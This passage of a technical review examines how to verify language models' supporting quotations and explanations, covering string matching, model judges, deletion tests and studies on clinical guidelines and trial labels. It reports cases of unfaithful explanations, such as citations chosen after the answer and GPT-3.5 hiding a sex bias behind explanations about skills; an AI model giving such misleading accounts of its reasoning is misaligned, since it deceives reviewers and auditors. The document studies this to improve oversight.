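A technical fault could also be responsible. The researchers limited each output to 500 tokens. According to *thinking level*, a documentation page for LangChain, a toolkit for building programs on language models, Gemini 3 models reason at the "high" setting by default. If this hidden reasoning counted towards the limit, some quotations may have stopped in the middle. A quotation cut off after "Eligible patients had" would still be an exact match, but no judge would accept it. Cuts at different points would also make the quotations vary between runs, and an output cut off before the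 quotation began would be invalid.

This would explain several of Gemini's oddities, but it is a guess. The preprint of *Show Your Work* links to a public repository meant to hold all the data and code, so someone could settle the matter by checking whether Gemini's rejected quotations end mid-sentence.

### Can one quotation justify the label BOTH?

Most of the remaining mistakes in all three models' labels involved the label BOTH, and the most common was labelling a BOTH trial METASTATIC. The BOTH label combines two claims about who could enrol, and the prompt allowed only one unbroken quotation to support them.

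Sometimes one quotation is enough. "Patients with locally advanced or metastatic pancreatic cancer" supports both halves of the label. So does "Patients with stage III or IV melanoma", if the reader knows that stage IV melanoma has spread to distant parts of the body. But an abstract may mention patients with localised disease in its second sentence and patients with metastatic disease in its seventh, and an unbroken quotation covering both would have to include everything in between. A model that quotes only one of the two sentences gives half the evidence, and a judge limited to two verdicts cannot record that.

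This could explain part of Gemini's result. A model that correctly labels a trial BOTH has a harder time finding a supporting quotation than one that mislabels it METASTATIC, because a phrase such as "patients with metastatic disease" looks like good evidence for the wrong label. GPT-5.2 also labelled accurately and had well-supported quotations, but it abstained in 15.7% of runs and may have avoided many of the difficult abstracts. The published results do not break down support by label, so they can't confirm this explanation.

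The other labels have a milder version of the problem. LOCALIZED means that patients with metastatic disease could not enrol. A phrase such as "women with early breast cancer" only implies this, and a strict judge might want the exclusion stated.

For some trials, no quotation from the abstract could have supported the correct label. Two people had labelled all 200 trials, one starting from the abstracts and the other reading the full articles, and they disagreed on nine. In seven of these, the abstract mentioned only metastatic disease, but the full article showed that the trial also admitted patients with localised or locally advanced disease, so the final label changed from METASTATIC to BOTH. If a model labelled one of these abstracts METASTATIC and quoted the relevant phrase, its answer was marked wrong even though the abstract supported it.

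The researchers propose letting a model return several short quotations, so that it could quote one sentence for each half of BOTH. A program could still check each quotation as strictly as before.

### Answering questions about clinical guidelines

Zhang and colleagues tested fourteen models on a task in which almost every statement needs its own evidence. They chose 74 subsections from four American guidelines on blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and the prevention of heart disease. GPT-4o-mini wrote three questions about each subsection: a request for a fact, a case about a single patient, and a question about how to discuss a treatment with a patient. All 222 questions should be answerable from the guidelines.

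Another model picked out the relevant sections once, and all fourteen models then received the same sections. The prompt asked for two or three short sentences, with a short verbatim quotation after each clinical claim. The researchers put each answer through these steps:

1. A program removed the quotations and split the answer into sentences, and a model discarded the sentences that made no clinical claim.
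2. A program checked whether a quotation followed each remaining claim.
3. A program checked whether at least one of the claim's quotations occurred in the guideline section that the model had named.
4. A model judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, decided whether the quotations that passed gave full support, partial support or none, or contradicted the claim.

A quotation passed the third step if it matched the section character for character, if it matched after normalisation, or if the fragments on either side of an ellipsis matched. Normalisation standardised case, spacing, quotation marks and dashes, and here it also removed the guideline's reference numbers, bullet points and table markup.

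The extra allowances made little difference for the strongest models. GPT-5.4, for example, needed normalisation for only 3.1% of its quotations. Only 44.8% of quotations from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, matched exactly. Another 23.9% matched after normalisation, and 31% still failed. GPT-4.1-mini relied more on ellipses, which accounted for 7.3% of its quotations, and about a third of its quotations failed.

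The next table follows the claims of six models through the steps. Every percentage is a share of all the claims the model made.

| Model | Claims | Followed by a quotation | Genuine quotation | At least partial support | Full support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 568 | 100.0% | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 536 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 612 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 73.5% |
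| Claude Opus 5 | 658 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 661 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 97.3% | 33.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 345 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% |

A string search would score the first five models almost equally. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 differ by only 0.3 percentage points on genuine quotations but by 38.5 points on full support. GPT-5-mini scores highest of all fourteen models on full support, so the larger and newer models did not necessarily choose better evidence.

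The small models lost many of their claims earlier, partly because of where they put their quotations. GPT-4.1-mini tended to collect them at the end of an answer, and the second step credited a quotation only to the nearest claim before it. By that rule, 49.6% of the model's claims had a quotation. Letting each quotation cover up to five claims would raise the figure to 86.3%, but a reader would then have to work out which quotation belonged to which claim.

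### What the quotations left out

When a genuine quotation from one of the stronger models did not fully support its claim, it almost always supported it partially. Claude Opus 5 had 645 claims with a genuine quotation, and the judge found full support for 244, partial support for 399 and no support for 2. Across all fourteen models, the judge found a contradiction in only 2 of the 7,049 claims with a genuine quotation. Irrelevant quotations were also rare. The judge found no support for 118 claims, and 86 of these came from the three weakest models.

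The judge also sorted the unsupported and partly supported claims into four types. These totals cover all fourteen models:

| What the claim does | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adds something that the quotation doesn't mention | 2,725 | 87% |
| Makes a recommendation stronger, as when "may consider" becomes "should" | 293 | 9% |
| Widens the group, as when advice for people with diabetes becomes advice for everyone | 115 | 4% |
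| Turns an association into a cause | 12 | 0.4% |

If a claim both overstated the quotation and added something to it, the judge recorded only the overstatement, so additions were even more common than the table shows.

One of Claude Opus 5's answers included the claim that a woman should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily, starting at 12 weeks of pregnancy, to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation gave the drug, dose and purpose but not the starting week, so a nurse would still have to open the guideline to check when treatment should begin.

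GLM-5.2 recommended two statins for patients at high risk, listed their doses, and wrote that they could lower LDL cholesterol by at least 50%. Its quotation named both drugs and described the reductions as "high-intensity", but gave no doses or percentage. A cardiologist would know that high-intensity treatment means a reduction of about half. The judge had instructions not to use outside knowledge, so it treated the percentage as an addition to what the quotation said. Even without the percentage, the claim would not have been fully supported, because the quotation lacked the doses.

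Additions of this kind depend on the model writing its own claims. A classifier chooses from a fixed list, so it cannot add a starting week to the label METASTATIC. Claude Opus 5's 37.1% is therefore a poor predictor of how it would perform as a classifier. The nearest equivalent in the cancer trials is the label BOTH, given with a quotation about only one group of patients. Detailed labels, such as *former smoker who quit within the past year*, create more opportunities for this error than simple ones.

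### Longer claims

A sentence that makes more points needs more evidence, and Claude Opus 5 wrote longer sentences than GPT-5.4. Of the claims with a genuine quotation, 52% of Claude Opus 5's had at least 35 words, compared with 29% of GPT-5.4's. Both models' quotations supported longer claims less often, but GPT-5.4's supported its claims more often than Claude Opus 5's did at every length.

| Length of claim | Claude Opus 5, fully supported | GPT-5.4, fully supported |
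|---|---|---|
| Under 25 words | 59.3% | 81.0% |
| 25–34 words | 42.6% | 76.4% |
| 35 words or more | 28.1% | 72.1% |

By a rough estimate from these figures, claim length explains about a sixth of the gap between the two models. If Claude Opus 5 had written short, medium and long claims in the same proportions as GPT-5.4 and kept its own success rate at each length, it would have fully supported 44.5% of them instead of 37.8%. (The 37.8% is slightly higher than 37.1% because it leaves out claims with no genuine quotation.) GPT-5.4 fully supported 76.9%.

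Claude Opus 5 quoted almost the same amount as Gemini 3.8 Flash, relative to the length of its claims, but Gemini fully supported nearly twice the share of its claims. Claude attached an average of 1.6 quotations to each claim, with 176 characters in each quotation, or about 1.2 characters of quotation for every character of claim. Its lower rate of full support was therefore not simply due to quoting too little. Its quotations must often have repeated a point already covered or included words that the claim did not need.

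### Evidence the models had read but not quoted

The answering model might have invented an addition, or taken it from a part of the guideline that it did not quote. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues took the partly supported claims that contained additions and had DeepSeek-V4-Flash search the sections the answering model had received. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had to copy out passages that supported the whole claim, and the program checked that those passages were genuine.

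The search succeeded for 316 of Claude Opus 5's 345 claims of this kind. Adding them to the claims that already had full support raises its total from 37.1% to 85.1%. GPT-5.4's total rises from 75.6% to 92.7%, so most of the difference between the two models disappears. In most cases, Claude Opus 5 had the evidence available but quoted only part of it. Claude Haiku 4.5 reaches only 38.6%, because the search did not cover claims that had no genuine quotation.

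The 85.1% may be somewhat too high, because the same model that found the new passages also decided that they were sufficient. The program confirmed that the passages were in the guideline, but the researchers did not have the support judge check them.

Evidence was missing partly because the prompt had asked for a "SHORT verbatim passage". The researchers reran all fourteen models with that one instruction changed to ask for a passage supporting every point in the claim. The quotations became 27% longer on average, and the share of claims that were fully supported rose to 54.0% for Claude Opus 5, 88.2% for GPT-5.4 and 88.6% for GPT-5-mini.

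Some of this improvement may be luck, because results varied between runs. With the original prompt, Claude Opus 5 scored 37.1%, 43.4% and 43.2% in three rounds, and the published headline figure is the lowest of these. Measured against the average of the three, the new instruction raised the score by about 13 percentage points instead of 17. Gemini 3.6 Flash gained only 1.1 points, less than its scores had varied with the original prompt. GPT-4.1-mini fell from 13.2% to 8.3% because it attached genuine quotations to fewer of its claims.

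Even with the better prompt, Claude Opus 5 gave genuine quotations for 97.2% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only slightly more than half of the claims. Anyone designing a classifier could easily reuse the prompt's instruction, but would need to test whether it works as well when the claim is a label.

### Checking the judge against people

Two of the researchers rated 70 pairs of claims and quotations without seeing the judge's verdicts. They chose the pairs so that the judge had found full support in 30, partial support in 30 and neither in 10. The judge agreed with each rater about as well as the raters agreed with each other. Cohen's kappa was 0.86 between the judge and one rater, 0.81 between the judge and the other, and 0.85 between the two raters.

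When the raters disagreed with the judge, they were usually more lenient. Both accepted all 30 of the judge's verdicts of full support. Of the 30 quotations that the judge had called partial support, one rater thought that 4 gave full support and the other thought that 5 did. The judge may have been stricter because it had instructions to choose the less favourable verdict when it couldn't decide.

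If human raters upgraded the same proportion of Claude Opus 5's partly supported claims to full support, the share of its claims with full support would rise from 37.1% to about 45–47%. This correction is rough because it rests on four or five cases and the raters also wrote the study. GPT-5.4's share would rise to about 79%, so the gap between the two models would remain large.

Other model judges also ranked the models in a similar order but differed in how many claims they rated as fully supported. Among claims with a genuine quotation, GPT-5-mini rated 38.9% of Claude Opus 5's and 76.3% of GPT-5.4's as fully supported, close to the original judge's 37.8% and 76.9%. Grok 4.3's figures were lower, at 29.6% and 64.1%. The choice of judge can therefore change a published support rate by more than ten percentage points for the same claims and quotations.

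## What a genuine and relevant quotation does not prove

The quotation "She stopped smoking in March" is in the clinical note and supports the label *former smoker*. But the model may have chosen the label for another reason, and the label may be wrong.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Suppose the note comes from a stop-smoking clinic and has the clinic's name at the top. A model might choose *former smoker* because of the name and then look for a sentence that fits. It would return the same quotation as a model that had relied on the sentence.

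Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. They argue that human judges can measure only plausibility, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. GopherCite's raters and the physicians who reviewed the passages in *EviDx* were therefore measuring plausibility.

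A quotation can also be faithful without supporting its label. If a model misreads "had a heart attack at 52" as being about the patient, the quotation shows the source of the mistake.

Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any short explanation leaves out some of what happened inside the model, so a critic can always find a case where the explanation doesn't match what the model did. They think it is more useful to find out for which tasks and inputs an explanation is faithful enough to rely on.

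### The deletion tests

Researchers usually test faithfulness by changing the source and watching the label. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets with human-marked evidence, set out two such tests. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the classifier gives its chosen label to the whole source *x*, and let *r* be the quotation. Then

comprehensiveness = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* without *r*)

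sufficiency = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*r* alone)

Suppose a classifier gives *former smoker* a probability of 0.95 on the full note, 0.10 without the quoted sentence and 0.93 on the quoted sentence alone. Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the sentence is removed, here 0.85. Sufficiency is the drop when only the sentence is kept, here 0.02. A faithful quotation should score high on comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low on sufficiency.

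DeYoung and colleagues found that the evidence people find plausible can differ from the evidence that influences a model's output. In one experiment on film reviews, they ranked words using two methods. The first used attention, the weights a network uses to combine information from different words. The second used LIME, which repeatedly alters the input and records how the output changes. The attention ranking agreed better with human highlights, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 for LIME, where 1 is perfect. But removing the words ranked highest by LIME lowered the classifier's confidence by an average of 0.187, compared with 0.129 for attention.

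The tests are harder to apply to large language models. Many services return only a label, so a tester has to send each version of the source many times and count how often the label comes back. Repetition also helps because the same input can produce different outputs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) notes that removing a single comma can change a model's answer. A tester should therefore delete unrelated sentences of similar length too, to see how often that changes the label.

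A label can also stay the same because the model can guess it. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite work in which models still predicted the sentiment of a text after researchers had removed every word that expressed it. In the sufficiency test, a label may also change because the input is odd. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) notes that a few words on their own look unlike the documents a model normally processes.

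### When the source repeats the fact

Suppose the patient's record includes both the clinical note and a discharge letter that calls her an "ex-smoker". The model quotes "She stopped smoking in March", and a tester gets these results:

| Text given to the classifier | Probability of *former smoker* |
|---|---|
| Full record | 0.97 |
| Record without "She stopped smoking in March" | 0.96 |
| Record without "ex-smoker" | 0.96 |
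| Record without either | 0.10 |

The last row shows that the label depends on the record including a statement that she stopped. Each such statement was enough by itself, so removing only the quoted one changed almost nothing. The quotation's comprehensiveness of 0.01 therefore doesn't show that the sentence had no influence.

Such a case could be what philosophers call overdetermination, in which both statements contributed, or preemption, in which the model relied on one but would have used the other if the first had been missing. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, argues that nobody should call a possible cause preempted without independent evidence. The deletion tests don't provide that evidence, because all four rows would be the same under either explanation.

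Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured the problem with questions about long illustrated documents. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and whose answers appeared in more than one place, and covered the passage that the benchmark listed as the evidence. GPT-6.1 Sol still got 94% of these questions right, but 53% when the researchers covered every copy they had found. Across four models, 41–56% of the correct answers stayed correct when only the listed passage was covered but not when every known copy was. Each figure is based on only 25–32 questions, and some answers stayed correct in the second test because the researchers had missed a copy.

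Repetition is common in some kinds of document. In the same study, the evidence for 14 of 26 questions about financial reports had a copy elsewhere. Hospital records may well be similar, since clinicians often paste earlier notes into new ones. Anyone running a deletion test on hospital records should first find every statement of the fact and remove them all together.

### Citations added after the answer

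*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) introduced a different test for models that answer questions from retrieved passages. The paper describes post-rationalisation, in which a model produces an answer without regard to the passages and then looks for a passage to cite. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters.

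The model first answered a question from five passages and cited one for each sentence. The researchers then copied four consecutive words from an answer to the end of a passage the model had not cited for it, and asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of an old Batman episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead.

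The citation moved to the altered passage in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% of cases on a set based on other web pages. Three versions of the model that other teams had trained to search for information, with rewards for correct answers, did no better.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may simply have been following instructions, since the prompt told it to answer only from the passages and the altered passage did contain some of the answer's words. They did not read a sample of cases to find out. The percentages measure how often four added words can move a citation, not how often the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful.

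Results for newer models are more encouraging. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, classify short descriptions of patients, employees and others and explain their answers. A second model then predicted how the first would classify a similar case, once with the explanation and once without. Including the explanation removed 11–37% of the second model's errors. For comparison, a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85% would remove 25%. The models' own explanations also helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer.

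Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were badly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. For instance, GPT-5.2 declined to swerve a car away from four men and into four women, on the principle of not intervening, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes.

These explanations were in the models' own words and could state a rule as well as a fact. A quotation such as "She stopped smoking in March" states only the fact, so it may help less with predicting other cases. The same experiment would work with quotations.

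### Influential passages that a lawyer could not use

Evidence can also score well on the deletion tests but be useless to a reader. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained LEGAL-BERT, a small language model specialised in legal text, to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation in a case. They used 1,573 cases with a violation and 1,573 without, and the model reached a macro-F1 of 0.77.

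LEGAL-BERT does not write quotations, so the researchers used two programs to extract the passages behind its predictions. MaRC looks for short passages that preserve the prediction when everything else is blank and whose removal weakens it. ISR scores words by seven methods and, for each case, keeps the passages whose removal changes the prediction most.

The researchers rescaled the deletion tests so that a higher score is better on both. A sufficiency of 0 means that the passages help the classifier no more than an empty input would, and 1 means that they work as well as the full text. A comprehensiveness of 1 means that removing the passages does as much damage as removing the full text.

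| | Random choice | ISR | MaRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

MaRC's scores are good, though partly by design, since it searches for passages with these properties. ISR's sufficiency is barely better than chance.

A legal expert then marked the important facts in ten cases, knowing that the court had found a violation in each. A second expert saw only the passages chosen by ISR, MaRC and the first expert in turn, and judged whether each set supported a violation and whether it was enough to infer one. ISR's passages failed both tests in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's failed both in seven.

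The main problem was that the passages were unreadable, although the title suggests a dispute about law. From one case about a flat in Moscow, ISR extracted fragments such as "agreement . 7 . on" and "the neighbours . 11 . on 5". The first expert had chosen whole paragraphs or long parts of them. Those selections were far more sufficient than MaRC's and shorter in total, at 3,959 tokens against 5,183.

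Namazov and colleagues also asked three language models to judge the same 30 sets of passages. This table gives Cohen's kappa between each model and the second expert when the model had no examples to follow:

| Judge | Is the evidence sufficient? | Does it support a violation? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 (27B) | −0.03 | −0.23 |

Showing the models some of the expert's verdicts raised Gemma's scores to 0.20 and 0.15 but lowered Llama's to 0.30 and 0.12. With so few cases, even Llama's 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.71. All three are old open models, and one expert supplied all the verdicts, so the results are weak evidence of how a current model would do.

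A language model that writes its own quotations will usually choose a readable sentence, and readers can easily accept that sentence as the reason for the label whether or not it had any influence.

### Evidence left out

Suppose the clinical note ends with one more line, "Restarted in June." The model still answers *former smoker* and quotes "She stopped smoking in March". The quotation is genuine and, read alone, fully supports the label, but the label is wrong.

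Checking the quotation alone cannot reveal that the model left out a line of the note that makes its label wrong. Suppose two notes are identical except that only one contains such a line. For both, the reviewer sees the same label and the same quotation, and the string search succeeds. The reviewer therefore has to give both the same verdict, although the label is right for one note and wrong for the other. Showing the neighbouring sentences helps only if the missing line is among them. Asking for more supporting quotations doesn't help, because the model can leave the line out of all of them.

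Someone who reads the whole note will reach the line about June and can see which statement is later and whether a doctor withdrew an earlier one. Namazov and colleagues included this kind of test in their guidelines. The expert reads the whole decision and considers whether the extracted passages leave out anything necessary. They dropped the test from the final study because they learned too little from it when the passages were already so poor.

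Comparing the model's quotations with human highlights may not reveal that the model left out contrary evidence. For some of the ERASER datasets, annotators marked all the evidence that supported the correct label but did not have to mark evidence against it. A model could therefore quote everything they marked and still leave out a sentence that contradicts the label.

Asking the model for the strongest evidence against the label as well would help, and takes less work than reading the full text. *Contradiction to Consensus* (2026) describes a fact-checking system that searches for evidence on each claim and, separately, on its negation. A classifier could search for evidence that the patient has stopped smoking and then for evidence that she still smokes, and a program could check both sets of quotations.

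Contrary evidence does not always overturn a label. A 2019 letter that says "smokes ten a day" is consistent with the person having quit last March, so a reviewer has to weigh the quotations rather than just count them. If the search finds no contrary evidence, the model's output is a claim about the whole source, which a quotation can't support.

### Labels that assert an absence

A quotation from the source cannot prove a label of absence, such as *no mention of self-harm*, because confirming the label requires checking the entire source. One quotation can, however, disprove it. A model might cite "Patient denies self-harm" as support, but that sentence mentions self-harm, so the label is wrong. The sentence would support a different label, *patient denies self-harm*.

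Designers can ask for other kinds of evidence instead:

| Remedy | What the reviewer receives | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Search log | The terms searched for and every match | Wording that nobody thought to include, such as "took all her tablets" |
| List of passages considered | Borderline passages and the reason for rejecting each | Passages that the model overlooked |
| Full reading of a sample | An estimate of how often the label is wrong | Mistakes in texts outside the sample |

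A search log takes little effort to produce, and if a program ran the search, anyone can repeat it to check the log. A model that writes the log itself could invent it. A list of the passages the model considered is more useful for judging what it counts as relevant. A psychiatrist might disagree, for example, if the model rejected "cuts to both forearms, says she fell". But a short list could mean either that there was little to find or that the model missed most of it.

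Reading a document in full can catch what a search misses. Yuan and colleagues used a language model, Claude, to label some questions as having no second copy of the evidence in the document. A second search of 30 questions with this label found no mistakes. Two people also examined 30 questions with this label, 15 from each of two benchmarks, and both found copies for four of them. The two samples were different and too small to prove that people did better, but a search for words and numbers can easily miss a fact that appears only in a chart.

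The sample has to be large if mistakes are rare. If one label in 200 is wrong, a person who reads 30 texts has an 86% chance of finding no mistakes. Finding none in 300 texts would make an error rate above 1% unlikely. Even if the error rate is low, some patients' notes may be labelled wrongly, so for a label such as *no mention of self-harm* a hospital would do better to have someone read every note where a miss could be dangerous.

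### Errors in the source

A patient who still smokes may tell a nurse that she stopped in March. If the nurse records this and the model quotes the record exactly as evidence for the label *former smoker*, the quotation is genuine and relevant, but the label is false.

The classifier had only the note to work from, and its label is correct if it means "she is recorded as having stopped smoking". But a researcher counting former smokers, or an insurer setting a premium, probably takes the label to mean that she has in fact stopped. Whoever defines the labels should state which meaning applies.

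Finding the statement twice is weak confirmation if one clinician copied it from another. Independent evidence would be better, such as a blood test for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine.

### When a good reason is enough

A quotation can help someone check a label even though it proves neither why the model chose the label nor that the label is right. The checker often needs a good reason to accept the label and does not need to know what caused it. A nurse who finds "She stopped smoking in March" and sees nothing later that contradicts it can accept *former smoker*, even if the model chose the label because of the clinic's name. A curator could likewise reject GPT-4o's answer of FVB/NJ without knowing what led to it.

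Herrewijnen and colleagues similarly suggest treating a model's explanations as arguments for people to weigh. But they also write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". That seems too strong for the nurse, who can check the reason against the record herself. The other gaps matter more to her because an omitted relapse or a patient's false statement would make the label wrong, while an unfaithful quotation for a correct label would not harm her patient.

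The cause of a model's output matters when people need to know whether the model decides fairly. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation potentially the worst case, because it has legal consequences.

In an example from *Walk the Talk?* (2025), GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, and it chose the woman 74% of the time. With the candidates' sexes swapped and everything else unchanged, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character but never sex. A quotation about the chosen candidate's "excellent problem-solving skills" would have been genuine and relevant. An auditor who read one application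 at a time would have found nothing wrong, because the bias appeared only when the decisions before and after the swap were compared.

Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) propose a remedy for such cases in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*. A second model deletes from the question everything that the original model's explanation did not credit, and the original model then answers the shortened question. If the explanation never mentioned sex, for example, the new question doesn't either. In a test with misleading hints, the correlation between how much a piece of information affected the answer and how often the explanation credited it rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B. The researchers chose questions on which the hint had changed the model's answer, so the gain would probably be smaller on other questions.

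A classifier could choose its final label from the quotation alone. The reader would then know which words the label was based on, but the classifier would lose context that might have corrected the label. Given only "had a heart attack at 52", it could not determine that the note was referring to the patient's father.

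## Combining string matching with human judgement

Together, a string search and a human reader can show how often a classifier's quotations give people good reason to accept its labels. The search is fast enough to run on every quotation, and it gives the same answer each time. Human judgement is far slower. The annotators who worked with Barrow and colleagues checked about 250 pieces of evidence an hour, so 100,000 would take one person 400 hours. Their passages were often only a few words long, so comparing quotations with a long medical note would take longer.

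Model judges fall between string matching and human judgement. Barrow and colleagues paid about $0.002 per verdict for GPT-4.1, or $200 for 100,000. A model judge can also change its verdict from one run to the next, so Zhang and colleagues asked theirs about each guideline claim three times and took the majority verdict.

It is sensible to check every quotation by string matching and have people read a random sample and the doubtful cases. The random sample shows how often quotations support their labels, and reading the doubtful cases corrects individual mistakes. The two sets of results need separate records, because doubtful quotations will fail more often than the rest.

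### Why matching comes first

If the software searches the source for each quotation before a person judges its relevance, it removes most of the invented quotations, which a reader who never opens the source could easily approve. The search also finds where each remaining quotation appears, so the software can show the reader the words around it.

Running string matching first also saves work when matching alone can settle a question. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) compared bibliographic entries written by AI agents with the correct entries. Exact or normalised matching settled 94.1% of the fields, and a model judge assessed the rest. Matching settles less when checking quotations, because a quotation that appears in the source may still be poor evidence for the claim.

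Someone also has to read at least a sample of the rejected quotations. Otherwise, a team can't tell whether its program is removing fabrications or throwing away good evidence.

### The joint rate

The share of quotations that pass both checks is:

share genuine and supporting = share genuine × share supporting among the genuine

Suppose a classifier returns 1,000 quotations and the program finds 960 of them in their sources. A person reads the 40 rejected quotations and finds that 25 have harmless alterations and support their labels, while the model invented the other 15. People then judge a random sample of 200 of the 960 matches and find that 150 (75%) support their labels. About 72% of all the quotations (0.96 × 0.75) therefore pass both checks.

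The 75% comes from a sample, so it has a margin of error. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is 0.75 ± 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200), or about 69–81%. Multiplying both ends by 0.96 gives 66–78% for the joint rate.

| | Good evidence | Bad evidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Found in the source** | about 720 | about 240 | 960 |
| **Not found** | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| **Total** | about 745 | about 255 | 1,000 |

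The string search caught only 15 of about 255 bad quotations, or 6%. It also rejected more good quotations than bad ones, so the joint rate of 72% is slightly lower than the share of usable evidence, which is about 74.5%.

The second number in the formula has to be measured only on quotations that matched. Suppose another classifier cites 1,000 quotations, of which 300 are invented and 700 are genuine. All the invented quotations fit their labels, and half of the genuine ones support theirs. The joint rate is 0.70 × 0.50 = 35%. If raters judged a sample of all 1,000 without checking the sources, they would approve about 65%, and multiplying that by 0.70 would give 45.5% instead of 35%.

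### When the string search matters more

The search catches more than half of the bad quotations only if invented quotations outnumber genuine ones that fail to support their labels. The first row of this table repeats the example, and the other rows change the numbers. In every row, all the harmlessly altered quotations support their labels.

| Classifier and source (1,000 quotations) | Found | Harmless alterations | Invented | Support among those found | Joint rate | Bad quotations caught by the search |
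|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 960 | 25 | 15 | 75% | 72% | 15 of 255 (6%) |
| Model that often invents quotations | 700 | 50 | 250 | 90% | 63% | 250 of 320 (78%) |
| Model that copies and chooses well | 980 | 10 | 10 | 95% | 93% | 10 of 59 (17%) |
| Badly scanned documents | 600 | 380 | 20 | 75% | 45% | 20 of 170 (12%) |

With badly scanned documents, the joint rate is only 45%, although 83% of the quotations are good evidence. The rate is low because the matching rule rejects good quotations, and reading a few dozen of the rejected ones would show this.

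Zhang and colleagues' results include real examples of both patterns. Claude Opus 5 made 414 claims without full support, and only 13 of these lacked a genuine quotation. Of the 259 such claims that Claude Haiku 4.5 made, 87 had no quotation, 63 had only quotations that failed the search, and 109 had a genuine quotation that did not fully support the claim. A program could therefore find more than half of Haiku's failures but only 3% of Opus's.

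The search's value depends on how serious the errors it catches are, as well as how many it catches. A lawyer who files an invented quotation may face sanctions, while filing a genuine but weak quotation usually just makes the argument less convincing.

### SafePassage, step by step

SafePassage, the system for Canadian refugee decisions, applies both checks automatically. A language model first generates each piece of information in a fixed format. A hearing date, for example, has separate fields for the year, month and day, plus a field for the words the model copied as evidence. SafePassage then aligns those words with the document and discards the extraction if the match is too poor.

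In the third step, the program turns the extracted information into a short statement, such as "Hearing Date: 2012-01-17", and pairs it with the passage from the document. A second model then scores whether the passage supports the statement. This step is meant to catch passages that appear in the document but don't support the extracted information. For example, one model had labelled a hearing private and given "date(s) of hearing" as its evidence. In another extraction, the evidence for the location Canada was "refugee protection division".

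Barrow and colleagues ran nine language models on the documents and had people annotate 1,500 of the extractions. They used 500 of these annotations to train small scoring models and apparently kept the other 1,000 for testing. The small models started from DeBERTaV3, a language model already trained to decide whether one text follows from another. The researchers also tested HHEM 2.1, a ready-made detector of unsupported text, and used GPT-4.1 as a judge, with three worked examples in its prompt.

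The next table shows how well each scorer found bad extractions. Precision is the share of flagged extractions that were bad, and recall is the share of bad extractions that the scorer flagged.

| Scorer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3, no extra training | 0.319 | 0.210 | 0.253 |
| HHEM 2.1 | 0.800 | 0.235 | 0.364 |
| DeBERTaV3, trained on GPT-4.1's labels | 0.937 | 0.705 | 0.804 |
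| DeBERTaV3, trained on 500 human labels | 0.950 | 0.724 | 0.822 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.878 | 0.782 | 0.827 |
| DeBERTaV3, trained on GPT-4.1's labels, then 500 human labels | 0.928 | 0.857 | 0.891 |

For every 100 bad extractions in the test, the best small model caught 86 and wrongly flagged about 7 good ones. GPT-4.1 caught 78 and wrongly flagged about 11.

The paper emphasises that 500 human labels take only about two hours to collect. But a small model trained on those labels alone only matched GPT-4.1. The model that clearly beat it was first trained on about 40,000 labels that GPT-4.1 had produced for some 900 other documents. At $0.002 each, those labels would cost about $80, so the method is still cheap. After that training, the model needed only 200 human labels to outperform GPT-4.1.

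The small model costs roughly seven cents per 100,000 verdicts, about a two-thousandth of what GPT-4.1 costs. It gives a probability instead of a yes or no, so a team can send the lowest-scoring extractions to a person first. But the researchers trained and tested it on the same few types of information from one kind of legal document, so a hospital would need its own labels. A current model judge might well do better than GPT-4.1.

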